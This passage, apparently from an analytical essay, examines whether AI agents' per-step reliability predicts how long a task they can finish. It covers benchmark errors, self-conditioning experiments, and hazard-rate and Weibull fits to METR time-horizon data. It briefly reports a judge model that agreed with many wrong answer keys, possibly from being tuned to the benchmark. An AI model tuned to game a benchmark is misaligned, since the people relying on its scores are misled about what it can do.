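Coding benchmarks have had similar problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing that benchmark, a widely used set of software repairs, with SWE-bench Pro, partly because of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the test material in training. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. If all of those were unsolvable, a rise from 95% to 99% on the working tasks would show up as a rise from 66.5% to 69.3% on the whole benchmark and suggest a horizon only 1.1 times as long.

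Faults can also make a model look better than it is. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks to look for wrong answer keys, by finding questions where stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the key. Some of the errors it found had been copied from older datasets. One model, built to judge other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys detected, against 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel think it may have trained on overlapping data or been tuned to the benchmark. Suppose a test has 2% wrong keys, and two models each get 99% of the sound questions right but match 78% and 38% of the wrong keys. They would score 98.6% and 97.8%, and the first would appear to have a horizon 1.6 times as long.

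Faulty questions explain only some of the errors models make on benchmarks. *MMGist* (2026) examined 23,250 items from benchmarks that combine images and text. Twelve models all failed on 695 of them, and manual checks found that 28% of those were defective, so most of the rest may be real failures. Vendrow and colleagues also found real mistakes after removing the bad questions. When asked which of two events came second, several models from early 2025 chose the first more than 85% of the time. A weakness like this would show up in a long task that depended on putting events in order, even if an average score hid it.

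### Benchmark items and real work

Even a flawless benchmark could be a poor guide to how accurately an agent performs the steps of real work. A benchmark question is usually complete and has a definite answer, while an agent partway through a job has to work with the results of its earlier actions and often has to decide what question to answer next.

The tasks that are easiest to grade are also the easiest to train on because, as METR's note on its limitations points out, developers can turn anything with an automatic grader into training material. A benchmark will therefore overstate real performance unless it is more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard to arrange. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, described a related problem with the suite METR was then using. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models,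 and many of them were in areas that developers were known to be targeting. Solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. In November 2026 it added work that calls for judgement, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Length may not be what makes some paid work hard for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price ought to be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours, and METR's researcher could not explain the result.

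If models improve mainly on the kinds of steps that benchmarks contain, the conversion formula will overestimate the gain in task length. Suppose half the steps in a job are coding steps like those in a benchmark, and the other half are decisions about what to do next. If an agent starts at 95% accuracy on both and improves to 99% on coding alone, it can finish jobs about 1.7 times as long as before, while the formula applied to its benchmark score gives 5.1 times.

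## Whether accuracy holds steady during a long run: controlled experiments

The argument's second premise is that steps succeed independently and at a constant rate. Success rates on whole tasks are weak evidence for this, because a model that is slightly unreliable throughout can finish as many tasks as one that starts perfectly and then deteriorates. Researchers have therefore built tasks in which a program can compute the correct result of every step, so they can see where in a run errors occur and what came before them.

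### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues wanted to test execution alone, so they gave the models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter English words. Starting from zero, the model added one word's number to a running total on every turn and reported the result. The main experiment used models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Google's Gemma3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

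All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, meaning more than half of its runs contained a mistake. With a steady accuracy of 99% per step, 86% of runs would still have had no mistakes at turn 15.

A steady accuracy of about 95.5% would also leave half the runs flawless at turn 15, so this result doesn't show that accuracy changed during the run. To test for a change, the paper reports accuracy for each turn separately. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the total it last reported, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes don't count against later turns. By this measure, accuracy still fell as the run went on.

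### Past mistakes or a long context

There were two plausible causes. Models often do worse as their context (the text they have to take into account) grows, whatever it contains. Or the models might have been reacting to their own mistakes, which also accumulate over a run. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100.

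Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone reduced accuracy. It dropped further as the researchers planted errors in a larger share of the earlier answers. The paper calls this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Harder questions can't explain the further drop, because the researchers chose the errors themselves.

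Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length. With a clean record, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy fell as planted errors increased. The paper suggests that self-conditioning arises because language models are trained largely to predict how a text continues, and a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, including patterns of errors.

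Models stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in the context. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns, but an agent debugging a program may need something it read two hours earlier.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) found a similar split within single long answers. Its benchmark covers more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and let the researchers corrupt chosen items in an answer and observe the effect on later ones. Later errors depended mainly on how much of the whole answer so far was correct, and less on whether the last few items were. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, but only up to a point. An item counts as correct only if it matches the fixed right answer, so in any task where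 later items build on earlier ones, some of the effect would come from earlier errors being carried forward.

### Models that reason before they answer

Self-conditioning disappeared in "thinking" models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether all their earlier answers were right or all were wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning.

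Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success on the task, which may weaken the models' tendency to continue a pattern. Or the models may have had less to imitate, because the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and the reasoning they wrote for each new turn didn't refer to their previous answers.

Removing earlier reasoning can also do harm. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. The model had to carry four large numbers exactly from call to call. It succeeded in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, which at a constant rate would mean about one error in every 400 calls. Another 71 runs never produced an answer, though the researchers had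 aborted some of these during development. When the software removed the model's earlier reasoning, the success rate fell sharply. The remedy for self-conditioning that worked on the running-sum task may therefore not work on other tasks, or for models trained to expect their old reasoning.

Thinking also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the most words they could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried managed no more than six. Among the leading models of 2025, all using written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the formula holds, GPT-5 was making about one error in every 9,750 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in every 1,900, so both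 would have scored close to 100% on a short test.

Newer models, tested on different tasks, still score lower when the tasks are longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that simulates events in a three-dimensional world. GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold, scored about a fifth as high on sequences of 13 fairly large steps as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. A constant error rate would also lower scores on longer sequences, so these results don't show drift.

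Other tests vary the length of the input. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and found that they became much worse at tracking a changing state as inputs grew. On many tests of recalling facts, by contrast, performance holds fairly steady with length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models did well on the easier kinds of state tracking but no better than chance on the hardest kinds once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Whether accuracy holds steady therefore depends on what the steps require as well as on the model.

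### New errors and inherited errors

A single mistake can make every later step of a run wrong, even if the model never makes another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record it had to write a running count, add two numbers, copy some text and flag any code it had seen before. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, Serval raised one of the model's recorded counts by ten. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, correctly adding one each time, so every later count was wrong.

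In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine mostly older models through 10,664 attempts at four kinds of task, such as tracking account balances and applying a series of edits to a string. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. If a step counts as wrong whenever the balance is wrong, a single early error would make later steps count as wrong too, so accuracy would fall even if the model's skill did not change. Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered after an error, which is equally consistent with this explanation and with self-conditioning.

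Serval scored the parts of each step separately and found that only one got worse during the run, which an average over the whole step would have hidden. Errors in adding and copying codes stayed at roughly 0.4% to 0.5% per step, while errors in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Part of the rise came from the design, since a code can't reappear after 300 steps until the run is at least that long, and the model missed repeats that came soon after the original no more often later in the run. But it also mistook new codes for repeats more often, once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it.

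When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the error rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Those counts are small, but they suggest that the error rate can rise without past mistakes. In the same experiments, inserting a block of irrelevant text before each record made the previously perfect count fail in all 20 runs. Agents read a lot of irrelevant text, so they may not stay accurate for as long as a model does on a task without it.

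### Steady decline or sudden collapse

If the per-step error rate is constant, the chance of success falls by the same proportion with every added step, a pattern called geometric decay. Several studies report this pattern. *seqBench* (2025) found it on puzzles with increasingly long solution paths. Its fitted curves imply a 50% chance of success at about 59 steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and at about one step for Llama 3.2 3B. Mittal compared three types of curve, and the geometric one fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

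Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, ran 6,000 trials on five older models, using tasks of 5 to 50 steps and leaving out specialised reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. They report that p^n fitted throughout. It fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet very well on a task of tracking seven variables, where the fitted accuracy of 98.7% per step predicts 52% success at 50 steps and the model achieved 55%. But on the same task, DeepSeek's model solved 38% of the 5-step problems against a predicted 79%, and 53% of the 20-step problems against a predicted 40%. On a task of rearranging a small grid, Claude solved 25% of the 10-step problems against a predicted 48%, and 10% of the 50-step problems against a predicted 2.5%. Lucky answers may partly explain why it beat the prediction at 50 steps, because about a fifth of its correct grid answers followed incorrect working. The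 figures are noisy, with only 40 trials at each length, but the gaps are wide enough that the formula is a rough summary at best.

In some tests, success drops abruptly as the task gets longer. In Mittal's most agent-like task, the model follows a hidden chain, inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of two and four links, 87% of the time on eight, and 13% of the time on sixteen. If the error rate per link had been constant, success on sixteen links would have been 87% squared, or about 76%.

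Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, found an even sharper drop in accuracy when they asked more than 100 model versions to count identical items in a list. Models counted perfectly up to some limit and then began guessing, often with round numbers such as 500. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items and soon answered 60 repeatedly. Newer models often had higher limits, but extra reasoning did not reliably raise them. GPT-5.4-mini counted less accurately when it had to answer a coding or reasoning question at the same time. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a sudden fall in accuracy after about 10 to 300 repeated operations, which take up far less text than the models can take in.

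Under the formula, the longest task a model can finish half the time is 69 times as long as the longest it can finish 99% of the time, but if accuracy drops suddenly at a cliff, the two lengths are almost the same. A user could then trust the model almost completely on tasks shorter than the cliff, but testing it on those tasks would not show where the cliff was.

Errors can also cluster at particular points. In Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, nearly half of the runs that never produced an answer stopped within the first 24 calls, and seven of the longer runs skipped the same eight of the 64 rounds. If the error rate had been constant, these failures would have been spread along the run.

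### A claim of faster-than-geometric decay

In *Beyond pass@1*, the largest study of this kind, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim that agents deteriorate faster than the formula predicts. They tested ten open models in 23,392 attempts at 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by the time a person would need: up to 5 minutes (short), 5 to 30 minutes (medium), 30 minutes to 2 hours (long), and more than 2 hours (very long). To calculate the effect of geometric decay, they assumed that medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks have four times as many. A model's success rate on long tasks should then be its short-task rate raised to the fourth power.

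They support the claim with two models that did worse than predicted, Qwen3 30B on long tasks and Mistral Nemo on medium ones. Taken together, the results for all ten models on long tasks show a different pattern.

| Model | Success on short tasks | Predicted on long tasks | Observed on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
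| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

On long tasks, eight of the ten did better than predicted, though some by less than the margin of error. The average success rate was 50.5%, compared with a predicted 45.6%. On medium tasks, six of the ten did worse than predicted, which gives the claim some support. But success hardly changed between long and very long tasks, with the average rising slightly to 52.1%.

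The comparison also depends heavily on the assumed factor of four. The long tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones, and with a factor of six, all ten models did better than the formula predicts. Measured in steps, the factor might be much smaller for some work. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls. Their data show that longer tasks are usually harder for agents, especially in programming, but they don't show that per-step accuracy falls during a run.

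### What synthetic tasks leave out

Most of these experiments use tasks that nobody would give an agent in practice. To add 2,000 numbers, for example, an agent would normally write a short program. The steps are also tiny and nearly identical, only one sequence is correct, and the model gets no feedback when it makes a mistake. In real work, an agent chooses among many actions, several plans may succeed, and a failed test or error message may reveal a mistake. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real tasks. It may not even be necessary when an agent can hand the repetitive steps to ordinary software.

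Evidence from realistic tasks agrees with the planted-error test but is harder to interpret. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of extended data analysis, problems specific to long interactions accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. The largest group was wrong intermediate results that spoiled later analyses, so these errors were at least partly inherited. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent that kept rewording the same useless search. They warn that the correctness of individual steps in such tasks is a matter of judgement.

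*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an early coding agent built on GPT-4 whose attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The first failure might have made another more likely, or the file might have been hard to edit, making both attempts likely to fail. Only an experiment that plants errors at random can separate these explanations, and so far that is easiest in artificial tasks.

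### How drift changes the argument

The chance of a flawless run is the chance that the first step is right, multiplied by the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. Every term assumes that no error has occurred yet, so drift on a clean record can change the result. Self-conditioning begins only after an error, so it can't shorten the horizon if a single error ruins the task. Chapra and colleagues call p^n optimistic because one error corrupts the steps after it. But they define p as accuracy when the previous state is correct, so later corruption doesn't change the probability of a flawless run.

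It can, however, badly distort an estimate of p. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right until its first error and 80% afterwards. Over 100 steps, it has a 37% chance of making no mistakes. Its average accuracy across all steps and runs is 92%, and putting that figure into the formula gives a success rate of about one in 4,000. Averaging over whole runs may therefore make error-free runs seem much rarer than they are.

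Drift on a clean record has the opposite effect. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate as a starting value plus an amount that grows with each step, and finds modest acceleration over runs of up to 60 steps. Even slow growth could shorten the horizon considerably. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.02 percentage points per step, reaching about 3% at step 100. The 50% horizon is then 47 steps, compared with 69 at a constant 1%. With the same drift, halving the starting error rate extends the horizon only to 62 steps, and reducing it to zero extends the horizon to 83. Halving both the starting rate and the drift extends it to 78 steps, still less than double. A formula that takes p from short tests would overstate both the length of task a model can finish and the benefit of improving its first few steps.

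Self-conditioning matters most when an error doesn't immediately ruin the work. The model in the example above makes about 8 errors per 100 steps, compared with 1 if it stayed at 99% accuracy throughout. Halving the error rate it has before its first mistake cuts the total to about 4.6. That prevents more than three errors per run, compared with half an error if accuracy stayed constant. Preventing the first error, or catching it early, is therefore more valuable because it also reduces the errors that follow.

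Drift also means that two models with the same accuracy on single steps can finish tasks of very different lengths. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) linked school mathematics problems into chains in which each answer feeds into the next question. A small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.8% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. Linking may make the problems themselves harder by putting unusual numbers into them, but the researchers argue that the model also lacked skills that single problems don't require, such as keeping track of intermediate values.

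They then trained copies of the model in different ways. Training on single problems raised accuracy on those to 86.8% but left success on chains of four unchanged at 6.7%. Training on progressively longer chains, up to five problems, gave 86.0% on single problems and 18.8% on chains of four. On a benchmark of single problems, these two copies would have scored almost the same, with the copy that did worse on chains slightly ahead. So the gain on long tasks can be larger than a short benchmark suggests, even when per-step accuracy has barely changed, and a higher benchmark score can bring almost no gain in the length of task a model can complete.

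## What success rates on tasks of different lengths reveal about the risk of failure

Researchers can check every step of an artificial task, whereas METR's tests mostly record whether an agent succeeded in the end. But METR's tasks vary enough in length to show how quickly success falls as they get longer. Since 2025, several researchers have used that decline to try to work out whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. They describe the risk with a hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next moment if the agent hasn't failed so far, and they measure time in minutes of human work.

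### A half-life for AI agents

The simplest possibility is that the hazard rate is constant, so every minute of a task carries the same risk of failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this assumption fits METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve, which needs one more parameter. This is the formula p^n with minutes of human work in place of steps, which avoids having to define a step. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Its 50% time horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope, because an agent that gets through one half-life without failing has a 50% chance of getting through the next.

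Ord checked the idea against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If the hazard were constant, the model's 80% horizon would be about 19 minutes. METR had estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

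The people METR tested did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. Another explanation, which he found less interesting, was that METR's figures combined people of different ability. The weaker ones fail early, so the success rate on long tasks mostly reflects the stronger ones. He added in a footnote that differences in risk per minute between tasks could have the same effect on the figures for AI agents.

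### The case for falling hazards

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It gives the chance of getting through a task of length t as:

S(t) = exp(−(t/a)^k)

Here a sets the scale and k, the shape, determines how the hazard changes over time. At k = 1 the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard falls by 24% if k = 0.6 and doubles if k = 2. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

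In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard within two weeks. He was persuaded because every model had a shape parameter significantly below 1, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The shape parameters also clustered around 0.6 and had hardly changed over the years, so the models had improved by lowering the hazard at every stage of a task.

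Hamilton's shape value for people accounts well for the result that had puzzled Ord. A curve with a shape of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours predicts 22% success at 12 hours. For the same 50% horizon, a lower shape means more success on tasks longer than the horizon but less on shorter ones. Suppose a person with a shape of 0.37 and an agent with a shape of 0.6 both have a 50% horizon of one hour. The person would succeed on 22% of eight-hour tasks and the agent on 9%. On five-minute tasks, the person would succeed 76% of the time and the agent 86%.

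Success rates on tasks of different lengths can't support the conclusion that the beginning is the risky part of a long job, or that an agent that has worked for several hours without a mistake has probably understood the job and will finish it. Those conclusions would follow if the risk of failure fell during a task.

### Two ways to fail 5% of the time

An erratic agent might fail 5% of its steps at random, while a systematic agent always fails on 5% of the kinds of step (anything involving time zones, say) and never on the rest. Both score 95% on a test of single steps. If we build 50-step tasks by drawing steps at random from a very large number of kinds, both complete about 8% of them. But the erratic agent completes any given task about once in 13 attempts, while the systematic agent completes the same 8% of tasks every time and never the others.

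The two agents' success rates differ when tasks repeat the same kinds of step, as real ones often do. Suppose each 50-step task uses five kinds of step ten times each. The erratic agent still succeeds on 8% of tasks, but the systematic agent succeeds on 77% (0.95^5), and its rate stays there if we lengthen the tasks by repeating the same five kinds. The systematic agent fails early on the tasks it cannot do and is never at risk on the others, so a plot of its success against length would show a hazard that drops to zero after the opening steps. Someone reading the plot might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes safer as it works.

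Less extreme differences between tasks have a similar effect. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing at each step of an easy task and a constant 10% chance at each step of a hard one. It completes 63% of tasks with 10 steps, 47% with 20, 34% with 40 and 22% with 80. This decline is much slower than it would be if the risk per step were the same for all tasks. The average risk per step is 5.5% at the start but about 1.2% among attempts that have lasted 40 steps, because almost all of those are on easy tasks.

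Demographers have known for decades that mixing groups with different risks produces this illusion. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out how much it matters for time horizons. Mixing tasks of different difficulty can make the hazard seem to fall faster than it does within each task, but never more slowly, so a fitted shape is a lower limit on the shape within tasks. Hamilton's 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises steeply as the agent works, depending on how task difficulty varies. In a simulation where the hazard was constant within every task, Zhao's fitted curve had a shape of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's figure for any leading model.

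METR's curve has the same limitation. Zhao proves that a hazard that rises within a task could have produced any such curve. More tasks and better measurements would make the curve more accurate but wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on the same task shows whether its failures are erratic or systematic. If each agent attempts randomly chosen 50-step tasks twice, the erratic agent succeeds both times on 0.6% of them, while the systematic agent does so on 8%, the same as its success rate on one run.

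The agents METR tested behave more like a blend of the two. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. If it had an even chance of success on each run of the tasks in that last group, it would succeed in all six of METR's runs on about 34% of all the tasks, compared with 1.6% if every task were a coin toss. Similarly, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were unanimous. An agent's failures near its time horizon therefore depend heavily on which task it gets. Luck still matters, since Princeton's tracker reports a substantial gap, for every model, between the share of tasks the model can solve at least once and the share it solves every time.

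Agreement between runs can't show how the hazard changes, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce it. Zhao's method compares the agreement with the decline in success as tasks get longer. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as it is to succeed once at a two-hour task. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 34% of the 20-step tasks and once on 34% of the 40-step tasks. These two rates match for any mixture, provided that long tasks have the same spread of difficulty as short ones.

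In Zhao's model, a task has to be 2^(1/k) times as long for the success rate on one run to fall to the rate of succeeding twice on the original task. If the multiple is exactly 2, the hazard is constant. A larger multiple means that the hazard falls as the task goes on (at k = 0.6 the multiple would be 3.2), and a smaller one means that it rises.

Zhao applied this to METR's two public sets of results, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. Judging by 95% intervals, no model had a multiple clearly above two. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect falling hazards, which is weaker than evidence that they don't fall.

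There was some evidence that hazards rise for the stronger models. The older release had five models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Their multiples were between 1.2 and 1.4, and all five intervals lay below two. The newer release had ten such models, with multiples from about 1.3 to 1.7, and nine of the intervals lay below two. An analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, instead asked how often four runs all succeed. On average, the 50% horizon for four successes was about 2.4 times shorter than for one, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

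The result for the newer release is fragile. When Zhao kept only tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten intervals lay entirely below two. None did on the tasks with estimated times either, though only six models had enough data. Zhao could not identify the cause but suggests it might be the mix of tasks or errors in the human times. The analysis also stops at models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. METR's later assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out too late in November for Zhao to use.

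Several assumptions behind the estimates are also open to doubt. For example, runs launched together might all fail because of the same server fault, and the extra agreement would look like a rising hazard. Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from batches started at least an hour apart. All five models in the older release still had intervals below two. In the newer release, only five of the ten models had enough such pairs, and three of those had intervals below two. A direct test found no clear sign that runs in the same batch agreed too often, but the test was weak. In simulations, it detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

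Random errors in the human times would probably have the opposite effect, making hazards seem to rise less than they do. A more serious doubt is whether short and long tasks are comparable. Interpreting k as a change in risk during a task assumes that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another three hours. METR's data can't test this assumption because they never include the same task at two lengths. If longer tasks tend to involve harder work from the first minute, success would fall quickly with length even if the agent's risk stayed constant throughout each task.

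The systematic agent's runs always agree, so its multiple is one, and Zhao's method would assign it the steepest possible rise in hazard. Yet the agent doesn't tire or lose track of its work. It completes every step until it reaches a kind it can't do, and there it always fails. A shape above 1 could therefore mean that agents deteriorate during a task, as models did in some of the step-by-step experiments, or that longer tasks are more likely to contain something they can't do. Zhao proposes separating these explanations by running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at different points, and by planting errors along the way.

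### How the shape changes the value of a small gain

Neither Ord nor Zhao works out what the shape would mean for the argument about small gains in per-step reliability, but it follows from the Weibull formula in two lines. Setting S(t) equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives:

t = a × (−ln s)^(1/k)

If an improvement divides the hazard by c at every point in the task, then (t/a)^k in the original formula becomes (t/a)^k / c, and the task length becomes:

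t = a × (−c × ln s)^(1/k)

Dividing the hazard by c therefore lets the agent finish tasks c^(1/k) times as long at any given success rate. Raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% corresponds to c = 5.1.

| Shape within tasks (k) | Hazard during a task | Effect of a 5.1-fold cut in hazard | Cut in hazard that doubles task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 15 times as long | 34% |
| 1 | Constant | 5.1 times as long | 50% |
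| 2 | Rises | 2.3 times as long | 75% |

A modest improvement in reliability lets an agent complete much longer tasks if the hazard (the risk of failure per hour) falls as a task goes on, because the later hours add little risk. If the hazard rises, the same improvement extends task length by less, because each extra hour is riskier than the one before.

The k in this formula is the shape parameter within individual tasks, which can't be determined from Hamilton's curves. Suppose the hazard is constant on every task and the fitted curve has a shape of 0.6 only because some tasks are harder than others. Dividing every task's hazard by 5.1 would then make the agent's time horizon 5.1 times as long, but someone who put 0.6 into the formula would overestimate the gain threefold. Taken at face value, Zhao's estimates for the strongest models in the newer release imply gains of between just under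 two times and a little over three times.

But these smaller figures apply only if the risk builds up while the agent works and the improvement reduces it by the same proportion throughout. Suppose developers instead train the systematic agent to handle four fifths of the kinds of step it always failed, so that it fails on 1% of kinds instead of 5%. On tasks that draw their steps at random, its 50% horizon grows by the full factor of 5.1, from 13.5 steps to 69, even though Zhao's method would assign it an extremely high k. The size of an agent's time horizon therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of an improvement. We also need to know whether the improvement makes the agent less error-prone in general or removes particular weaknesses.

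In the version of the half-life essay on Forethought's website, Ord adds that dividing the hazard by some factor lengthens the horizon at every success rate by the same factor, whatever the shape of the curve. This is true only when the hazard is constant. At k = 0.6, halving the hazard makes every horizon 3.2 times as long. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, and Ord used the claim to infer that the hazard had been halving about every seven months. But the two horizons would grow at the same rate under any fixed shape, and at k = 0.6, cutting the hazard by 34% every seven months would have produced the same doubling.

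### How little the data settle at high reliability

The fitted curve gives an agent's average success rate on tasks of a given length, regardless of why success declines with length. Someone who hands the agent an unfamiliar task therefore doesn't need to know whether the hazard rises or falls. However, the curves differ widely for the short tasks that an agent almost always completes.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and its success curve follows a constant hazard, its 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours and its 99% horizon about 9 minutes. If the curve is instead a Weibull with a shape of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.5 hours and the 99% horizon about 30 seconds. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach 10 hours after about three and a half years under the constant hazard and about six years under the Weibull curve.

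Hamilton found that his Weibull curves fitted the data almost as well as METR's kind of curve, though Ord pointed out that they put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's kind gives. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible apart from the data, but his main conclusion was that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

Even if everyone used METR's kind of curve, small differences in its slope would strongly affect the estimated 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. Zhao's fits give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a 50% horizon of 218 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 664 minutes. But Claude's curve is less steep, so extending both curves to 99% gives horizons of about 2.3 minutes for Gemini and 20 seconds for Claude. These 99% estimates don't establish that Gemini, the older model, is more dependable on short tasks, because both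 lie far from the part of the curve that most of the data determine.

METR does not publish 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones, for which it is harder to design tasks and measure human completion times. The results would also be more sensitive to broken tasks, much as a few faulty questions distort scores near the top of a benchmark. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to show a similar trend. METR may be right about the growth rate, but the current length of the 99% horizon would still be unknown.

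Estimates of the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, its 80% horizon, already differ widely. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's results with a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. This gives two 80% horizons, one for a task of typical difficulty for its length and one for a task picked at random, which might be unusually hard. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated the first at about 21 minutes and the second at less than one minute. Moss argued that METR's estimate of 15 minutes was close to the typical figure and so overstated what the model could do by about a factor of ten.

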